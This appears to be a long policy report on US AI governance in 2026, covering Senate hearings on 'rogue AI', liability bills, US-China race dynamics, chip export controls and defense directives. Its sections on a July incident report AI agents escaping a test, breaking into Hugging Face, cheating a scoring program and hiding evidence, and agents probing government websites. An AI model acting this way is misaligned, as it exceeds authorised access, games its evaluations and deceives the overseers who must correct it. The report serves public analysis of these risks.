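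Gaudette testified about weaponization rather than loss of control. He described an attacker using an AI system against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The AI directed the attacker toward the network that runs the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said that AI was mainly making known attacks faster and easier, and he asked Congress for better information-sharing laws and a clearer federal contact for utilities under attack. Some of these measures, such as changing default passwords, would also help against an AI agent acting on its own.

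### Hawley's case for liability

Hawley, who chaired the hearing, focused mainly on who should pay for damage caused by AI agents. He called agents a product and said that a company that makes a product recklessly should be responsible if it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had announced plans for a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal hacking laws apply to both.

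Hawley said he was unsure whether AI could cause human extinction, but his argument does not depend on that. It follows from his concern in 2023 that a few corporations would control the technology. He complained that AI executives warned that their products were out of control, then asked for an antitrust exemption and regulations they would write themselves. Treating the agent as a product makes it harder for the company to blame the agent.

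Ohm said that existing law offered some ways to sue, including state negligence and product-liability law and the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Criminal law is a worse fit, because hacking statutes usually require proof of intent, a standard lawmakers wrote for people. Cohen and colleagues had asked in August whether a company could be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, when the intruder was an autonomous agent.

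Ohm wanted to amend that act so that people could sue developers and deployers for an agent's cyberattack. He also proposed strict liability when agents cause death, serious injury or damage to critical infrastructure, which means a victim would have to prove that the product caused the harm but not that the company was careless.

Under Hawley's standard, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI had been reckless in the July incident, which would depend on what OpenAI knew about its agents beforehand. Ohm's strict liability probably would not apply, because nobody has reported an injury and a platform for sharing code may not count as critical infrastructure. Ohm's proposed right to sue for cyberattacks would cover the incident. The day before the hearing, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking a court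 to bar the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit."

A lawsuit can also make a company hand over documents, so liability might reveal some of what METR was not allowed to examine. But liability works only if somebody can identify the harm and the company can pay for it. It would help least with the outcome that worried Bengio and Gladstone most, an irreversible loss of control, because by then there may be no court to sue in.

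### Whether it counts as loss of control

Under the stricter definitions, the incident was clearly not a loss of control. Gladstone's definition requires AI to escape all human efforts to contain it, and these agents did not. Hugging Face stopped the attack within days, so regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. On the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, the incident looks like a "deviation," the mildest category.

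The European Union's wording is harder to apply because it depends on whether people can reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI did not direct its agents during the attack, and it could not decide to shut them down over an attack it hadn't discovered. The AI Kill Switch Act covers unintended goals outside structured testing, so whether it applies would depend on whether a test still counts as a test once the agents are inside another company's computers. Rep. Ted Lieu probably thinks the act should cover such a case, since his office published an article that used the incident to argue for the bill. The article said the models had roamed the internet unchecked for four days and that a person who did the same would have committed a felony.

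The incident also partly supports the older argument about why a system might resist correction. The agents sought access, allies and secrecy in pursuit of a trivial goal, a passing score, as instrumental convergence predicts. But the argument's most alarming prediction is that agents will resist being switched off, whereas METR found agents trying to fool a scoring program.

Kokotajlo and others who want binding rules can fairly claim that their warnings described real behavior. The agents hid evidence of their cheating, as Kokotajlo feared more capable ones would. Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "our warning shots." Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence that what happened in July was a major warning shot and might be the last.

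The word "last" makes the warning hard to test. If an incident is evidence of danger, and a quiet year is evidence that agents have learned to hide, nothing the agents do could count against the warning. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from people who can watch the models closely, such as embedded evaluators. They could, for example, give more capable models the same impossible tasks and the same chance to communicate. If the models consistently reported the problem instead of cheating, and the evaluators had good reason to think the models had not recognized the test, Kokotajlo's side should become less worried.

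Skeptics can fairly reply that OpenAI told these agents to break into software, gave some of them impossible tasks, and failed to isolate them properly. On this view, the July incident was a security failure in an unusual test, and the victim's defenses worked. Moody objects to the word "rogue," saying it unhelpfully treats software as human and obscures important issues. But researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) said that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable. Skeptics should change their minds if agents do the same thing during ordinary work for a customer, or keep going after engineers try to stop them.

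The Commission's argument for an AGI program rests on China's progress, and these incidents don't change what we know about that progress. Its members could also repeat Jack Clark's point that Americans at least hear about such failures, although the German case shows that they may hear about them late. Kokotajlo's statement that agents had seriously compromised OpenAI's infrastructure should worry the Commission more. If investigators found that agents had exposed model weights or security credentials that a foreign spy could use, it would show that loss of control could also make the United States lose the race.

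CNAS wanted voluntary reporting first, with a plan for compulsory rules in reserve. Under that approach, the weeks of silence about the German website are a reason to move to compulsory rules, though prompt reports of the next few incidents would be a reason to wait.

Critics of the security framing can point out that the public learned most of what it knows from published reports, journalists and a hearing open to the press. OpenAI's redactions protected its commercial secrets. The case for the secrecy provision in the AI Kill Switch Act would be much stronger if criminals used the published reports to repeat the attack.

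## Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

At the "Rogue AI" hearing on 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo described a future in which companies put AI systems in charge of building the next AI systems, with less and less human supervision. The senators then argued about China. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were caught "between a rock and a hard place," because slower development could put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not set similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted to strengthen safeguards but keep building. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," she said. Gallego questioned this view of China. Liu reported that he asked whether a country that had severely restricted the internet and social media would suddenly let rogue agents "go crazy" in its controlled economy.

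Ernst and Gallego could both be right. Ernst predicted that China would keep improving its AI if the United States stopped, and Gallego predicted that Beijing would not tolerate agents it could not control. The Chinese government could punish a company whose agents escaped its control and still press it to build a better model. How much either prediction matters depends on how likely a disaster is.

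### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race to build the most powerful AI or hold back. Winning the race is worth 10, trailing is worth −5, and if both hold back, each gets 4. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 2.5 on average. Each country that races also adds a chance *q* of a disaster, such as a loss of control, in which each side loses 100.

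| What one country gets | Its rival holds back | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 4 | −5 − 100*q* |
| It races | 10 − 100*q* | 2.5 − 200*q* |

If the risk *q* is below 6 percent, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Between 6 and 7.5 percent, each does better by doing what it expects the other to do. Above 7.5 percent, a country does better by holding back even if its rival races, because the extra risk from a second racer is worse for it than trailing.

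Even when the risk is low, the two countries end up worse off than they could be. At a 2 percent risk, each gets −1.5 if both race and 4 if neither does, but they race anyway because a country that races alone gets 8. Inspections could change that. Suppose a country that cheats on an agreement not to race is caught with probability *d*, early enough for its rival to catch up and make the race even. Cheating is then worth 8 − 9.5*d* on average, which is less than 4 once *d* is above 42 percent, so inspectors who caught half of all cheats would be good enough.

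Someone more afraid of China might put the harm of trailing at 50 instead of 5. Racing against a rival that also races is then the better choice up to a risk of 30 percent. The threshold for racing against a rival that holds back stays at 6 percent, because a country in that position is in no danger of trailing. Between 6 and 30 percent, each side should now hold back if the other does and race if the other races. Fear of China is a reason to race if there is no agreement, but it also makes an agreement that both sides can check much more valuable.

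Nobody knows the value of *q*. In the 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put the long-run chance of extinction or a similar outcome from a loss of control at 10 percent. If two racers create that risk between them, *q* is 5 percent, just low enough to make racing the better choice in the example. But the example treats the disaster as only ten times as bad as winning is good. If it were a hundred times as bad, the thresholds would fall to 0.6 and 0.75 percent.

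People who disagree about slowing down may therefore disagree about the size of the danger, what China would do, or whether anyone could verify a slowdown. In the example, the choice is also all or nothing, but a country that is ahead can slow down without stopping. How much it can slow down depends on the size of its lead.

### How long the lead is

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single index of AI capability. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best models. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models from any country had been only four months behind closed ones since January. Many of the strongest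 open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between the two countries this year may be shorter than the seven-month average.

Four to eight months is about as precise an estimate of the American lead as these measurements allow. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese companies kept their pace, that lead would last eight to 16 months, or four to eight if the American companies stopped completely.

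Chinese estimates of the gap are mostly shorter. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state-run newspaper China Daily, quoted Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, who put the gap at two to three months. It also cited Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that Chinese models were about 3 percent behind, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, and a figure of 2.7 percent for March from Stanford's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence had the gap at 9 percent in May, so its percentages and Stanford's clearly measure different things. Neither converts easily into time, because good models get similar scores near the top of a test even when one is much more useful.

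The Chinese experts quoted in China Daily were less triumphant than its headline. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, said Chinese models were weaker at demanding reasoning and at using tools, the abilities an agent needs most. Yu also said Chinese AI chips often run different software, so developers lose time adapting models to them.

These comparisons cover only models that testers can access. OpenAI announced in September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model at the time, because of safety concerns. A company that slows its releases can therefore appear to be losing its lead when it is not. Chinese companies may be holding models back too, though their strategy of publishing models gives them less reason to.

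The United States has a larger lead in computing power. Anthropic, in a paper with two scenarios for 2028, calls it the most important ingredient of advanced models and says that democracies lead substantially. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the advantage at tenfold and estimates that the concrete measures safety advocates want would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. That estimate is a good answer to the claim that testing and reporting rules would lose the race, but it does not cover a real slowdown. The essay notes that most people who want to pause AI altogether want China to pause too.

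A tenfold advantage in computing power has produced a lead of only seven months, perhaps because Chinese developers use their chips more efficiently. They may also be copying, which is the explanation two House committees gave in November.

### The House committees' report on Chinese models

The House Select Committee on China and the Homeland Security Committee had been examining American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models since April, according to the Select Committee's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release dated 20 November. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes a coding tool. The chairmen compared the models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later spent $5 billion to remove.

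The third finding of the full report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, bears most directly on slowing down. The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. Federal investigations had found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect the models' answers, which they could then use to train their own. Copying can keep a developer close behind the model it copies, but copying alone will not take it further. When an American company releases a better model, it also raises the level its imitators can reach.

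If the finding is right, slowing frontier AI development in the US would slow China as well. The committees, however, recommend a competitive American open-weight model, better tracking of which models companies use, and penalties for illicit extraction. Outsiders can't easily judge how much of China's progress is copied, and some of the evidence may be in the report's classified annex. Epoch AI's figures fit the finding, since Chinese models have trailed American ones for three years. But a country with fewer chips might also trail without copying.

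The chairmen also wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds" in critical areas, particularly hacking. They cited an American developer's report from September that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the best open-weight model, also from Zhipu, and put the gap at six to seven months. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) had found that another Chinese model performed well below the newest American ones.

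These results are only a month or two apart, and the committees' alarm does not really depend on the length of the gap. Chinese models that trailed by half a year were harmless until American models became so good at hacking that their own makers withheld them. A Chinese company then reached the same level and published the weights. The committees estimate that removing the safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. They describe breaches at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

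That is a case of weaponization. Slowing American developers would not recall the published weights. It would only delay the next dangerous level of capability, and the delay would be longer the more Chinese companies depend on copying American models.

Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the United States has bet on having the best models and could lose ground to cheaper ones that companies can download. China Daily reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model in the previous month on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models. Those developers tend to care about price, so the ranking overstates the Chinese share of the whole market. But to the extent that the contest is over price and adoption, slowing work on the most powerful models would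 do little to weaken the US position.

### Whether Beijing would restrain its own developers

Gallego inferred from China's censorship that Beijing would control AI agents. Chinese rules partly support this inference. Since August 2023, to offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The service's answers must also reflect "core socialist values." No American law requires a similar assessment before release.

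But those rules exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a similar escape from a Chinese laboratory would probably have begun in a system that the 2023 rules did not cover. The agents' cheating also contained no forbidden content for censors to find.

Chinese officials have at least recognized the risk of losing control of AI. China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, in which governments acknowledged possible problems in controlling the most capable AI. In September 2024, a Chinese national standards committee published a framework that goes further, listing the risk that AI might one day seek power and try to take control from humans. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties. Mahnken was wrong when he told the House in 2025 that he suspected nobody in China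 was discussing such concerns.

China's open-weight strategy is the strongest evidence against Gallego's inference. A government that mainly feared uncontrolled agents would be unlikely to encourage companies to publish models that anyone can modify and run abroad, where Chinese police have no power. Yet the House committees quote a State Council directive to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence." They also report that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. It could do so for safety or, as the committees suspect, for commercial advantage, and the restriction alone would not show which.

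### Chips sold and withheld

Beall argued to the House that the United States can be careful if it also slows China, mainly by controlling advanced chips. The Trump administration has applied these controls inconsistently. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released on 19 November. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Tencent was to get 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000, and both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

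Meta, one of the largest American buyers, planned to own 350,000 of Nvidia's leading chips in 2024, and the approvals covered about two and a half times that many. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China. The approvals have therefore probably done little to close the gap so far, but they show how much of the lead the government was prepared to give up by allowing the sales.

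Supporters of such sales argue that Chinese companies will otherwise buy from Chinese chipmakers and strengthen them. This is a reasonable argument about the chip industry, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the United States must not slow its AI companies by even a few months, since the chips could help China catch up more than a modest slowdown would.

The politics changed in November, after reports that US intelligence officials believed a businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Her former company was already accused of helping China obtain restricted chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese companies get Nvidia chips. Members of both parties called for investigations and for stricter export controls in the annual defense bill. The Commission's proposal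 that month, which would have made chip sellers certify that American customers had enough chips, was milder than what some members now wanted.

Anthropic has asked for similar controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei wants Congress to attach three chip bills to the defense bill. The controls would benefit Anthropic commercially because it competes with Chinese companies, but they also follow from Amodei's case for slowing down.

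### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI at two meetings in the autumn of 2026. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The change makes the term less useful, because an agreement about "super intelligence" could now cover an ordinary chatbot.

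The arrangement included a hotline for reporting incidents. This would be useful if one country's agents got into the other's networks, because the victim might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. Such an intrusion is plausible, since OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had broken into or probed US and Australian government websites without authorization (Lau and colleagues, September roundup). But a hotline works only if the caller knows there is something to report, and OpenAI did not find out about the attack on Hugging Face until about a week after it began.

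At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the United States and China to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump said he opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) has the same contrast in its headline. Xi's position commits China to little while Washington refuses, so it is weak evidence of what China would sign. It still complicates the claim that China would never accept limits, because the opposition to global rules that day came from Trump.

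The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2023 Allen had told senators that China refused every Pentagon request to discuss military AI, so it is progress that the leaders discussed it at all. The agreement Bessent described is also much broader than the one Xi and President Biden reached in November 2024, which was that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

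*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the new understanding would work. Compliance would be very difficult to check. An inspector can count chips or see a data center from a satellite, but cannot easily tell whether an officer really considered an AI system's recommendation before approving it. The understanding also does not limit the race itself, since both countries can train ever more powerful systems while keeping humans in charge of their military use. In the worked example, it might lower *q* slightly, but it gives neither side a way to find out whether the other is holding back.

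### The September pledges

In the month before the talks, American companies had promised to slow down by themselves. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to self-improving superintelligence. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

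*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for the change. AI's growing ability to help build its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of agents might do. In 2023, Amodei had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or control. By 2026, he argues, models had become useful subjects, so extra time would produce better safety research.

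Amodei proposes three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic immediately committed to do and Hobbhahn later asked Congress to require. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

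He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordinated pacing would not cost the United States its lead. A year or two is longer than any recent measure of that lead, so both claims can be true only if China also slows down, whether because of export controls, an agreement, or having fewer American models to copy. After the essay, the company's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for blocking sales of the most advanced chips to China (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

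Altman agreed the same day and promised evaluators the same access. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the essay but made no similar commitment, so two of the four leaders firmly promised to let outsiders in, which was the easiest step.

The critics questioned Amodei's motives and authority. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that the plan would concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but doubted that the industry should police itself. Karpf also noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A leading company does gain if everyone slows down together. It would gain less from letting outsiders report its failures, the part of the plan that Anthropic adopted without waiting for its competitors.

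Anthropic had earlier argued that a pause by one laboratory would only change who was in front, as quoted second-hand in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026). The same reasoning applies between countries, but the pressure is stronger between companies, because Chinese models trail by months while the leading American laboratories are often only weeks apart. Much of the pressure that people attribute to China therefore comes from rival American laboratories. According to Lau and colleagues, *The New York Times* reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about poorly supervised model tests to avoid delaying releases.

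OpenAI slowed down the most at first. It paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and announced three days later that it would withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. In mid-November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked second in the world behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On 18 November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis counted as Google's fourth model in seven weeks.

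These releases show that OpenAI's pause was short or covered only some of its work, and that the pledges did not stop competition between American companies. They do not prove that anyone broke a promise. Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting and that progress would still seem fast, and OpenAI may have spent the seven weeks between its announcement and the new release fixing what had worried it. Releases are a poor measure of pace, because a company can train faster and release nothing. Kokotajlo's proposal to limit the share of computing power spent on AI research would be easier to check, provided evaluators inside the companies could see the figures.

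In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He asked for a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. But he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

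Ernst might have said much the same about a pause. They disagree about how much caution the American lead allows, and Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that it allows reasonable precautions. A lead of four to eight months leaves time for tests, inspections and some delay, but an extra year or two would require China's cooperation or much tighter control of chips.

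## What the defense and intelligence agencies did with the warning

A lead of four to eight months makes people safer only if someone uses the time. Between October 2024 and October 2026, presidential orders and the annual defense bill assigned parts of that work to a civilian testing office, the Pentagon's second-ranking officers, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Director of National Intelligence. These orders cover loss of control under other names, such as "system autonomy" and "controllability," usually near a longer passage about staying ahead of other countries, and none makes it the main subject.

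### Biden's memorandum of October 2024

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), which President Biden signed on 24 October 2024, never uses the phrase "loss of control," but one of its orders bears on the problem. It gave the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing office, 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests would examine whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior," or automate the development of other models with such abilities.

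The memorandum required only the institute to examine autonomy. It gave the NSA 120 days to build classified tests of hacking ability and the Energy Department the same time to do so for nuclear and radiological dangers, but both assignments concerned weaponization. It listed weapons, hacking and harassment as topics for the institute's guidance to developers, but not autonomy.

The memorandum also borrowed definitions from Biden's 2023 *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which listed the ability to evade human control through deception as one mark of a dangerous general-purpose model. But it gave agencies few instructions about loss of control. The nine risks they had to watch for in their own use of AI included privacy harms, bias, leaked data and operators who trust a system too much, but not a system that works against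 its operators. The office of the Director of National Intelligence had to help identify foreign threats to American AI companies and weak points in the supply chain that a foreign power could disrupt. The memorandum also told that office, the NSA and other agencies to prioritize research on making AI safe and reliable, but did not specify whether that included loss of control.

Trump took office 88 days after the memorandum was issued, before its 120-day and 180-day deadlines. He revoked the 2023 order that day, but the memorandum formally stayed in force until June 2026.

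### A new name and the AI Action Plan

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under the U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published the next month, CAISI would evaluate Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, write testing guidelines for other agencies, and lead the evaluation of frontier models for national-security risks. The plan's examples of those risks were cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It left out autonomy, which Biden's memorandum had listed alongside hacking and weapons. The plan also gave a new reason to test American models: they probably showed what capabilities foreign adversaries would soon have.

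The plan did more to address control as a research problem. It acknowledged that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood." It recommended that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative research, work with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on interpretability, AI control and resistance to attack. The plan's reason was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense, where lives are at stake.

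The same research would help anyone trying to keep a superintelligence under control, and Jeff Alstott had recommended some of it to senators in 2023. The program also required nothing of AI companies, so the administration could support it without regulating them. But the plan set no budget or deadline for it.

### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

Congress went further in the defense bill for fiscal 2026, which required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on artificial general intelligence by 1 April 2026 (U.S. Congress, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). Negotiators published the provision in December 2025 (DefenseScoop, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, 2025), and it became law on 18 December. The committee's co-chairs are the Pentagon's deputy secretary and the vice chairman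 of the Joint Chiefs, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services.

The committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence," a term the law does not define. It must forecast how such systems might develop and plan how the Pentagon would adopt and oversee them. The plan must consider whether commanders could still override an AI system, which is the closest the law comes to addressing loss of control. Two of the six main tasks concern what America's adversaries might do with advanced AI. None specifically covers what the Pentagon would do if an American AGI stopped obeying, though the general instruction to reduce risks could cover that.

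The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the report. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold point out in *The NDAA* (2026), written for the Institute for Law & AI, that the committee might meet only three or four times before then and that the law gives it no staff or money of its own. They found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed, although the law does not require an announcement. Senator Jim Banks had asked the Pentagon for a briefing in March and suggested topics about competition with China.

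Another section of the same law requires a standard method for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. The method is due in June 2027 and the first assessments of major systems in January 2028. A major system is one with at least 500 users a year, excluding those used only for research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues worry that this definition leaves out some of the most powerful systems. The July break-in at Hugging Face supports their concern, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test.

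Lawfare notes that the law also requires the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states, a priority the Harris brothers had urged. Early drafts of the fiscal 2027 bill cover autonomous weapons, AI purchasing and adversaries' AI abilities, according to Basumallik and colleagues.

Without waiting for the committee, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." This is the most direct answer to the warning from a Pentagon leader in these documents. Hegseth made the same kind of comparison as Kuiken's case for an AGI program, but put no figures on either risk. "Imperfect alignment" could mean anything from a chatbot that misreads an order to an agent that resists shutdown, and his judgment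 is much easier to defend for the chatbot.

### The older rules on weapons

When Pentagon officials say that people will stay in control of AI, they often mean the standard in Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, which is older than the debate about loss of control. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not require a person to steer the weapon or approve each shot. Basumallik and colleagues quote Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person can assess an area, decide to launch a weapon there and then let it operate by itself.

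So a drone that picks its own targets inside that area can comply with the directive. It would be out of control if it attacked somewhere else and nobody could recall it. The directive mainly limits what commanders may delegate, but Congress was warned about systems that act beyond anything they were delegated to do.

Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before development, and three have to approve it before use. The deputy secretary can waive these approvals for an urgent military need. Under the fiscal 2026 law, the Pentagon must tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days. No comparable federal procedure applies before a developer starts training a frontier model.

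### Anthropic and the Pentagon

According to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Anthropic refused in February 2026 to drop two contract conditions that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes," designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers.

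Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reports Hegseth's position that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI products. A good argument for this position is that voters can remove a president and Congress can question a general, but neither can do much about a company's terms of service. A supplier that can refuse some uses might also withdraw its product during a war.

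The government's AI Action Plan contains one of the best arguments for Anthropic's limit on weapons. If developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, a company has good reason not to want its model choosing whom to kill. The two sides disagree less in principle about the limit on surveillance, since the administration later banned unlawful surveillance too. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, thinks the unresolved question is who decides what surveillance is lawful, and he wants Congress to settle it. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

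The designation essentially barred Anthropic from federal contracts, Klare writes, although many agencies still used its models in some way. The company sued, and the case was in federal court in September. In October, Anthropic warned investors that the suit could damage its reputation whatever the outcome, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

This dispute was about whether the government or its supplier controls how the military uses an AI system. Nobody involved had lost control of one, but the dispute still affects developers worried about loss of control, because a company that refuses a military use on safety grounds now knows it might lose its other government business too.

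### Two directives in June 2026

By then the administration was also worried about hacking. Anthropic had announced that its Claude Mythos model was very good at finding flaws in software. In May, Trump shelved a draft order on advanced AI, telling reporters that he did not want to "get in the way" of the American lead over China (Fortune, 2026). He signed a version on 2 June without a ceremony.

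*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models." Developers may then let the government examine these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in its section on these models authorizes mandatory licensing.

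An agent that can't break into computers will find it hard to escape, so a test of a model's hacking ability also partly tests whether it could escape. But the NSA would normally see a model only when it was nearly ready for release. That would be too late to catch an escape during internal testing, like the one at OpenAI about five weeks after Trump signed the order.

The second directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), replaced Biden's on 5 June. It requires the AI that security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed." A system that nobody can monitor or correct would be a fair example of loss of control. The Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA had 120 days to write a joint strategy for managing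 AI risks and to submit testing methods. Agencies must also prioritize research on controllability if Congress funds it.

These requirements cover the systems that security agencies use. Biden's memorandum had called for the AI Safety Institute to test models meant for the public, and the new one has no equivalent. The new memorandum again focuses on other countries when it instructs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI.

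The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable or degrade an AI system the military relies on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. These rules are mainly a response to the dispute with Anthropic, and they make sense if the danger is a supplier that changes its mind. But they could do harm if the AI system itself is dangerous, because the engineers who know the model best might be unable to turn it off. The government would need its own reliable way to shut the system down and people trained to recognize when to use it.

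Klare reads the two directives as a turn toward caution and names the rogue behavior of advanced models as one cause. Horowitz sees them as continuing Biden's policy more than changing it. On loss of control, the directives' public texts support Horowitz more than Klare, since neither discusses a model that escapes its developer.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The accord that Trump signed with six companies on 29 September, after the summer's incidents, addressed such behavior. It says companies should make sure their models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways," according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Companies are also supposed to monitor alignment during training, which is when OpenAI and its outside investigators have found some of the problems.

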